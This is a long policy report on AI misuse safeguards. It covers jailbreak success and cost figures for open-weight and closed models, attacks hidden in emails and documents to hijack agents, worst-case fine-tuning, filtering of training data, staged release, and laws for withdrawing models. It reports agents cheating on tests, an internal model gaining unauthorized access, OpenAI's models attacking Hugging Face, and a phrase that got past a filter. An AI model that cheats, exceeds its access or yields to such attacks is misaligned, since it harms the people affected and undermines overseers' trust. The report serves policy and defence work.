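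GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tested each model with the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. These attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

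It is less clear how easily Kimi's agents can be diverted. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities, censorship and downloads, and its later evaluation of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

Open weights are less of an obstacle to fixing this weakness than to preventing misuse. The person running the agent is usually the one harmed, so they have a reason to switch to a safer model, but nobody can make the switch for them. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Any agent a company built on R1-0528 will keep the weakness until the company replaces the model or adds its own protection.

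The results on misuse are worse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the US ones.

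But GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Unlike the 30 requests, none of these tasks stated a malicious purpose, and security professionals do the same kind of work. Like Artificial Analysis, CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any.

In a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. One test involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, which ran without their filters. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

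The evaluators published these results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The evaluations of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic followed with a study on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

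Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so its comparison needs some independent support. FAR.AI found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% with a simple attack. The model had come second in Arena's comparison of open-weight models, which used requests without jailbreaks.

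GLM-5.3 may also be more prone to unexpected actions. It repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI can put standing instructions, an action reviewer and a reasoning monitor around the agents in its own products. Whoever sets up an agent with a downloaded model has to provide these safeguards themselves. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent gets and the sandbox it runs in.

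### Testing the worst case before release

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so they have good reason to find out before release what people could turn it into. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with web browsing available. For hacking, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles similar to the tasks in ExploitGym.

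The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights in August 2025.

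This kind of test suits open-weight models better than a jailbreak test, because it doesn't rely on refusals that an attacker can remove. But it measures only the worst that the developer can achieve with the methods of the time, and the weights remain available as methods improve. Further training can greatly increase what the same base model can do. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

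Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone testing GLM-5.2 for the worst case in June would have had to anticipate the training behind that increase, and Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Outsiders could try similar training on the published weights, though few have Z.ai's computing power, data and staff.

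Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a large cumulative increase in capability. If each new open-weight model were 10% more capable than the best one before it (an invented figure), every release would look like a marginal increase, yet capability would more than double after eight releases, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed risk level avoids this problem, so it is the stronger part of the argument for releasing gpt-oss. However, OpenAI was judging its own model and had a commercial interest in the answer.

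### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can also try to limit the dangerous knowledge an attacker could extract by filtering the data before training, for example by removing texts on how to make a virus more dangerous. A model may retain this knowledge even after it has learned to refuse, but if it never saw the texts, it has to learn the material from somewhere else.

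According to Casper, filtering the training data in this way makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. But he also says that current techniques withstand only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the parameters based on a batch of examples. If the couple of hundred steps include the tenfold gain, an unfiltered model would withstand perhaps 20. If they describe other techniques, a filtered model might withstand a couple of thousand. In either case, filtering would make an attack harder and discourage some people, but it would be unlikely to stop a skilled team that had the right texts.

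Filtering also doesn't stop users from supplying the missing information themselves. A capable model can read a paper that was not in its training data, and an agent with web access can search for one. Filtering should still help where the dangerous details are hard to find, because users can't supply details they don't have.

Filtering training data seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out many texts on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant, but writing attack code depends on the same programming skills that customers pay for. GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew as Z.ai expanded the model's later training, which also made it better at ordinary programming. Removing hacking manuals from the original training data might not have prevented much of that growth.

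Filtering biological material out of a model's training data also withholds that knowledge from legitimate users. A developer can switch off a hosted model's filter for a vetted virologist, but to add the missing knowledge it would have to train the model further or build a second version. Training data also has to be filtered before release, so this method cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

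### The benefits of open weights

Users can benefit when nobody can recall a model. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not lose it in a shutdown like that of Fable 5. It could also keep patient records on its own computers, a benefit that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recognized in a 2024 report. NTIA added that open weights let more people take part in AI research, including those with few resources, and make the market less dependent on a few large developers.

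Open weights also helped Hugging Face respond when OpenAI's models attacked it. Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but their misuse safeguards led them to refuse to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Vetted access to a hosted model with looser filters could have met the same need, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

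Some defensive uses do not require public weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. It could have run those scans while keeping the weights private, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, whose partners have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. CAISI could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test closed models with their filters off. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

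Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. His first argument is strong for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but weaker for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, because people don't yet have an equivalent and the developer can still decide not to publish it.

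## How the weakest capable model limits what the others' safeguards achieve

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI predicts that an attacker who is refused dangerous help by one model will probably try others until one provides it, unless the attacker first settles for something less harmful or attracts the attention of security staff. If so, everyone's protection depends largely on whichever frontier models within an attacker's reach have the weakest safeguards, and one company's excellent safeguards may achieve little.

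### The cheapest model sets the price

The effective barrier for a task is the lowest cost of breaking any available model that can do it. If *n* available models can do the task, and breaking them costs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, then

effective barrier = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

FAR.AI's average search costs from July were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,000 each for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that these four models can do the task and no others can:

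| Situation | Effective barrier |
|---|---|
| Costs as FAR.AI estimated them | $58 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol become ten times as expensive to break | $58 |
| Grok 4.5 becomes as expensive to break as Fable 5 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both become as expensive as Fable 5 | over $14,000 |

Anthropic and OpenAI can't raise this barrier by improving their own safeguards. xAI can raise it only to $278, because Gemini would then be the cheapest model to break. Nearly all the benefit comes when the last weak model improves, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. This is a good argument for a shared minimum standard like FAR.AI's.

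Each task has its own barrier. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break overall, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in biology. The barrier in biology is therefore probably above $58 if an attacker can choose only among the four models. Attackers can also choose open-weight models, though, which Davies found about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and someone who downloads a version without refusals pays nothing to break it.

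The main expense is then the work itself. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Compared with that cost, the difference between $58 and $278 hardly matters. A jailbreak price of $14,000 would matter only if attackers had no access to a model like GLM-5.3.

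The formula also assumes that the attacker knows which model is cheapest to break. If an attacker instead tries FAR.AI's four models in random order, giving up on each after spending $300, they waste an average of $200 on strong models before reaching a weak one. Breaking the weak model costs another $168 on average, for a total of $368. (This treats $58 and $278 as fixed prices, though they are averages.) Strong safeguards therefore still raise costs for an uninformed attacker, but attackers can reduce those costs by reading public rankings.

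### The chance that one of several models gives in

For someone with a single question, break rates are more relevant than search costs. If an attacker tries several models once each, and each gives in with its own probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

provided the attempts are independent. Gray Swan's biological break rates were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. One try at each gives

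1 − 0.971 × 0.967 × 0.938 ≈ 11.9%,

almost twice the chance of success with Gemini alone.

However, the same formula gives a 17.5% chance for three attempts on Gemini. If every attempt were independent, the attacker would do best to find the weakest model and keep using it. Switching helps in practice because one model may refuse a particular request every time, while another model's safeguards don't cover it.

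Different models also share weaknesses, so the 11.9% estimate, which assumes their failures are independent, is too high. If every attack that worked on one of the OpenAI models also worked on Gemini, trying all three would succeed 6.2% of the time, the same as trying Gemini alone. If no attack worked on more than one model, the chance would be the sum of the three rates, 12.4%. The 11.9% estimate is close to that upper limit. Astra and Sol come from the same company and generation, so their failures probably overlap the most. If Sol failed whenever Astra did, and Gemini's failures were unrelated, the chance would be 9.3%.

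Timm and colleagues found both shared and separate weaknesses in the models they broke. They give three examples of techniques that raised the success rate across models and subjects, and three whose effects varied. They chose these six as illustrations, so the even split doesn't show how common shared weaknesses are.

Shared weaknesses can also let attackers develop a method on a poorly guarded model, where failures have few consequences, and then use it on a better-guarded one. This reduces the effort needed to break the better-guarded model, an effort that the formula for the effective barrier treats as fixed. FAR.AI's results suggest a limit to this method, since 385 of its expert attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and none of them was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

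### When the other model can't do the job

A model counts toward the effective barrier only if it can do the task. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in July's joint British and American evaluation, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's weak safeguards made no difference for attacks that only the US models could carry out.

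That protection shrinks as the weaker models improve. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests.

A developer can also keep a model from lowering the barrier by making it less capable. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before it released the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks in tests that the UK AI Security Institute published on December 8 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It might have done better without the cut.

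Attackers can also divide a job between several tools. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign in which suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers went after targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands. Someone could also give the harmless-looking parts of a job to a strong, well-guarded model and the rest to an open-weight model. The open-weight model then only has to handle the openly harmful parts, so testing each model alone can overstate how much safeguards hinder an attacker.

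### When switching exposes the attacker

Every hosted model that an attacker tries is another chance for a company to notice. The formula for several models also applies to detection. Suppose each of three services had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of detecting the attempts, independently of the others. The attacker would then face a 27% chance of detection by at least one.

Providers do detect misuse. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban alone may be a small setback, since a person can open another account, but Anthropic also passes information to authorities and other companies. Users can also give away a lot through their requests. In a case OpenAI described in February 2026, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister,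 and the model refused. The same person also had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, so OpenAI learned about a much larger program.

An attacker who goes straight to a downloaded model avoids this risk. Many appear to do so, although avoiding safeguards may not be their main reason. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm cited by OODA Loop, found that DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customize. The people hosted services catch are therefore more likely to be careless, inexperienced or dependent on an ability that open-weight models lack.

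### When attackers give up

Some people will stop after a refusal, especially if they acted on impulse or lack the skill to run a large model themselves. Nobody knows how many, because a company sees only that the requests stopped, not whether the person gave up, opened a new account or found another model.

Anthropic's records are consistent with attackers avoiding the best-guarded models, but the evidence is weak. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The others used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. However, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about a quarter of that period, and criminals may have chosen the older models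 because they were cheaper or already built into their tools.

An attacker can find weaker safeguards without leaving Anthropic by switching to one of the company's older or smaller models. A developer that strengthens only its flagship may therefore leave an easier way to do the same task on its own service.

### How much time strong safeguards buy

If open-weight models eventually match every closed one, safeguards on the best model can only delay the spread of its dangerous abilities. How long they delay it depends on how far behind the open-weight models are.

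Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. He took the leading open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The first closed model to do as well was Claude Fable 5.1, and it had done so 93 days before.

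The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. For an ability at exactly Fable 5.1's level, strong safeguards would have delayed unrestricted access by those 64 days. No open-weight model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, so the delay for its abilities is still growing. Raschka left out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

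Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures the gap with Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares this with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April, and 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

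AISI's July estimate starts lower, at four months, while its estimate for most of 2025 was longer:

| Estimate | Type of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |

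The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December fits this range. Its weights came out in November and it matched a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability available to everyone had increased.

The choice of tests affects all such estimates. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them to the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

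The delay can also end sooner if a hosted model with weak safeguards catches up before an open-weight model does. On Epoch AI's general index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 when it became public on October 13, about six weeks after Raschka's date for Fable 5.1. If Google's model had been as easy to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in July, the delay from Fable's safeguards would have been six weeks instead of nine. Google could still have watched for misuse and tightened its filters, which Moonshot can't do for downloaded copies.

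Whether a few months are useful depends on what defenders do with them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. This works best for software, where a maintainer can sometimes write a fix in days. But Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that a fix can help attackers until users receive it, so faster updates also matter. In biology, five months is probably too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, though it might be enough to improve screening of DNA orders.

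Uren (2026) argued in a June cybersecurity newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. He has a point if the aim is to keep Mythos's hacking abilities away from attackers permanently. The restriction was still worthwhile as a way to gain time, because AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight model was several months behind. Restricting each new closed model can gain more time, as long as the lag persists.

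### Unexpected actions depend on the model in use

The weakest-model argument applies to misuse, because it assumes a person who looks for a model that will comply. It doesn't apply to unexpected actions, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files, because users don't seek these out. The risk of such actions depends on the model in use and the safeguards around it.

Improving one model helps its users directly, even if worse models remain available. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A company that gave its agents 1,000 similar tasks could expect about 141 cases of cheating with Opus 5 and 41 with Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7's higher rate would not affect that company's agents.

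Other people's agents can still harm an organization, as Hugging Face discovered in July. For society as a whole, this risk depends more on the average strength of models' safeguards, weighted by how much work each model does, than on the strength of the weakest model's safeguards. A poorly restrained model that few people use adds little to this risk, but it can matter for misuse if even one determined attacker uses it.

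The two risks interact if strict filters push legitimate users toward a model with fewer protections, because the agent they get may also be more likely to act beyond its task.

### When safeguards block the defenders

While responding to the attack, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 because the filters on hosted models could not distinguish its security team from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) noted that this part of the disclosure attracted more attention than the attack.

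An attacker can prepare in advance and choose a model that doesn't refuse, while a defender often discovers in the middle of an emergency that its model does. Hugging Face could switch models because hosting open-weight models is its business, but Bianco writes that switching still delayed its response. Most organizations lack the machines and experience to do the same. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their model refuses and have a fallback ready. He works for a company that sells security services, but Hugging Face gives similar advice from its own experience.

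Vetted access to models with looser filters is a better response to the case than dropping hosted models' safeguards, provided that defenders obtain that access before an emergency. The case doesn't show that those safeguards should be dropped, and Hugging Face explicitly rejected that conclusion.

Vetted access has its own drawbacks. Someone has to check each applicant, and small organizations may struggle to qualify. The defender also has to send sensitive material to another company. Hugging Face kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house by using its own servers.

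Every vetted account gives attackers another way to reach the strongest model. If stealing or borrowing an account is easier than breaking the public version's safeguards, the model's abilities are only as well protected as those accounts. If 200 vetted organizations each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one loss would be 87%. The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but a larger program makes it harder to know who is using each account.

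Developers could reduce the burden on defenders by considering what open-weight models can already do. Blocking a model from analyzing attack logs achieves little when GLM-5.2 can analyze them on a company's own servers. Strict filters are much easier to justify for abilities that no weakly guarded model has, because they still delay misuse. For other abilities, a filter mainly stops people who won't look for another model, and the developer has to weigh that benefit against the legitimate work it blocks.

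## Limiting access before release and ordering withdrawal after it

A model is easiest to withdraw while few people have it, because the developer knows who they are and their work does not yet depend on it. Developers can use this period by releasing a model in stages. Once the model is on general sale, withdrawing it depends on how well the developer has prepared and on what the law allows a government to order.

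### Five stages of release

| Stage | What it can reveal | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model's abilities and its behavior on long tasks | Everything except harm already done to outsiders |
| Vetted partners | What experts can do with the model when its safeguards are loose | Any partner's access |
| Limited preview | Whether production safeguards obstruct ordinary work | All access, with little disruption |
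| General sale | Rare failures, and jailbreaks that the public finds | All access, with great disruption |
| Open weights | What people do with altered versions | Nothing, for copies that people have downloaded |

Internal use is the easiest stage to reverse, but it can still harm outsiders. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never released. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts an earlier case at Anthropic, in which an internal version of Mythos gained unauthorized access and the company found out when the model emailed a researcher. Booth adds that no law governs the security of models in internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards need to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

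Anthropic has offered its Mythos models only to vetted partners since it announced their hacking abilities in April 2026. In June it put Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5 but adds filters, on general sale. By the end of that month, the US government had approved about 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Vetted partners can show how useful or dangerous a model's abilities are, but they can't find weaknesses in filters that their version lacks. Partners who worked with Mythos could not have discovered that the words "Fix this code" would get past Fable's filters, so Anthropic had to test those filters separately.

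Publishing a model's weights deserves the longest wait because it is the only release step that nobody can reverse. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 14 days after announcing the model, and CAISI's assessment came 20 days later. If CAISI could have finished its assessment just as soon without the weights, Z.ai would have had to wait 34 days after the announcement to see the results before deciding whether to publish them.

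### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, for about 20 organizations, which it did not name. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the models' capabilities to the US government, which asked it to start with a small group. It is unclear who chose the group. OpenAI describes the organizations as trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* calls them government-approved.

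Before the preview, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards, both before and during the preview. The preview's users were there to show whether legitimate work could go on normally. When a filter flags a possible serious violation, it can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, so the safeguards can slow down permitted work as well as block it.

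Twenty organizations can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each ran 10,000 sessions and none saw a serious failure. Using the method FAR.AI applied where its own testing found nothing, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 200,000. At that rate, 100 million sessions after general release could still produce about 1,500 serious failures.

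The real uncertainty is larger because the preview's users differ from the public. Trusted partners have little reason to attempt misuse, and even in Gray Swan's contest, only about a quarter of the participants broke any safeguards, though all of them were trying to. Partner companies include few of the students and hobbyists whose harmless questions a filter might block. A small group may also never run agents on the scale of OpenAI's July test, in which a few agents' discoveries spread to hundreds of others through a shared service.

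Expert testing before general release can also leave basic questions open. METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. Its estimate was 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

On July 21, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as publicly available, so the preview had lasted less than four weeks. That is long enough to find an overly strict filter, but probably too short to learn what people will build with a model.

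### The 2023 plan for responding to incidents

The idea that developers should prepare to restrict a model after release is older than any of the models in this report. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers. Others will arise later, for example when users connect a model to new tools. Borrowing from cybersecurity, they propose a four-part process:

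1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides in advance what will trigger a restriction and who can order it, and arranges fallbacks for customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff follow the model's behavior and use, and pass worrying cases to the people who can act.
3. **Execution.** The developer applies the restriction, alerts the authorities and customers, and moves customers to the fallbacks.
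4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer fixes the model, restores service and changes its plans to reflect what went wrong.

The restrictions range from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. Between these extremes, a developer can limit how often people use the model, remove features or forbid certain uses. It can also keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. In one hypothetical incident, the developer sharply limits prompts per hour but exempts listed customers such as emergency services.

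A second scenario shows why an allowlist may not be enough. Someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and attackers use it to develop prompts that get past the filters on a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's developer considers keeping it available to customers on the allowlist, but shuts it down for everyone after deciding that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The scenario is an early example of how a poorly guarded model can weaken the safeguards of a better one.

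Some of these measures are now in use, though it is hard to tell how much the 2023 plan influenced them. OpenAI has a rapid-response process that reproduces new jailbreaks, ranks and fixes them, and adds them to later tests. Anthropic has a round-the-clock jailbreak team that resembles the security operations centers O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It also uses Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) built the plan into a wider framework, but that framework was also a proposal and doesn't show that companies had adopted the plan.

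Of the missing measures, a usable allowlist mattered most in June. Because Anthropic lacked one, it cut off everyone to comply with an order that covered only foreign nationals. The plan's industry-wide standards were also missing, and companies began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks only after that shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues also warned that shutdowns would become harder as customers came to depend on models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Like Fable 5, both went offline before many people relied on them. The plan excludes open models because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there.

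### Reporting duties and the July attack

A government can't order a response to an incident it hasn't heard about. Two recent laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, the duty applies only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face fell well below those thresholds, so OpenAI disclosed it by choice.

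Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the bill the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that companies will report only the most serious incidents.

One argument for a high reporting threshold is that AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a duty to report every broken rule would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. But a law could also avoid this by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission, however small the damage.

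The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would come close to this. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, regardless of how much damage results (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July attack would probably have qualified. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20 and disclosed it a day later, so it would have met a deadline that started on July 20. If the security alert of June 27 had counted as an incident and the deadline had started then, OpenAI would have missed it.

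Neither state law allows officials to withdraw a model. Both laws also depend on developers knowing what their models do. This makes the laws less useful for downloaded copies, because someone who downloads a model has not trained it and is unlikely to count as its developer. A state can enforce the duty against a foreign company mainly through the company's business in that state.

### Powers to stop a model

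Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

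The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could therefore order Z.ai to stop offering such a model in Europe. A recall would not remove copies already on private computers, and a developer with no assets in Europe might ignore a fine.

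The United States has no comparable statute. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause under which the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but argues that the administration's actions since April amount to licensing in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls can keep foreigners from using an American model but do little to restrict a model that a Chinese company has built and published.

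As of early December, three bills in Congress would let the government block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release and, almost as soon as the law passed, issue emergency orders to halt a model.
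- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, sale or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, with a new one for each renewal. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

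These rules would probably have made June's order against Anthropic harder to issue, because a few known software flaws seem unlikely to threaten 50 lives. But the bill doesn't clearly settle Anthropic's main argument, that other models could do the same. The bill counts only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", which seems to favor Anthropic, but its separate exception for public information helps the government's case, it seems, by requiring a source "other than a foundation model".

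| Law or bill | Hosted models | Open weights | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | Can stop further supply, but not recover copies | Covered if they supply the EU |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Reporting only | Little information about private copies | Enforceable mainly through local business |
| FRONTIER, July text | Could suspend for a limited time | Covers publication of weights, but could not recover copies | Covered if they operate in US commerce |
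| MONITOR and SAFE AI | Could block before release | Could prevent publication, but not recover copies | Enforceable mainly through US business |

The FRONTIER text covers open weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification. But its emergency orders apply to developers, so a company that only hosts a model someone else trained appears not to be covered. If a foreign developer ignored an order, the government would need some other power to make American hosts remove the model.

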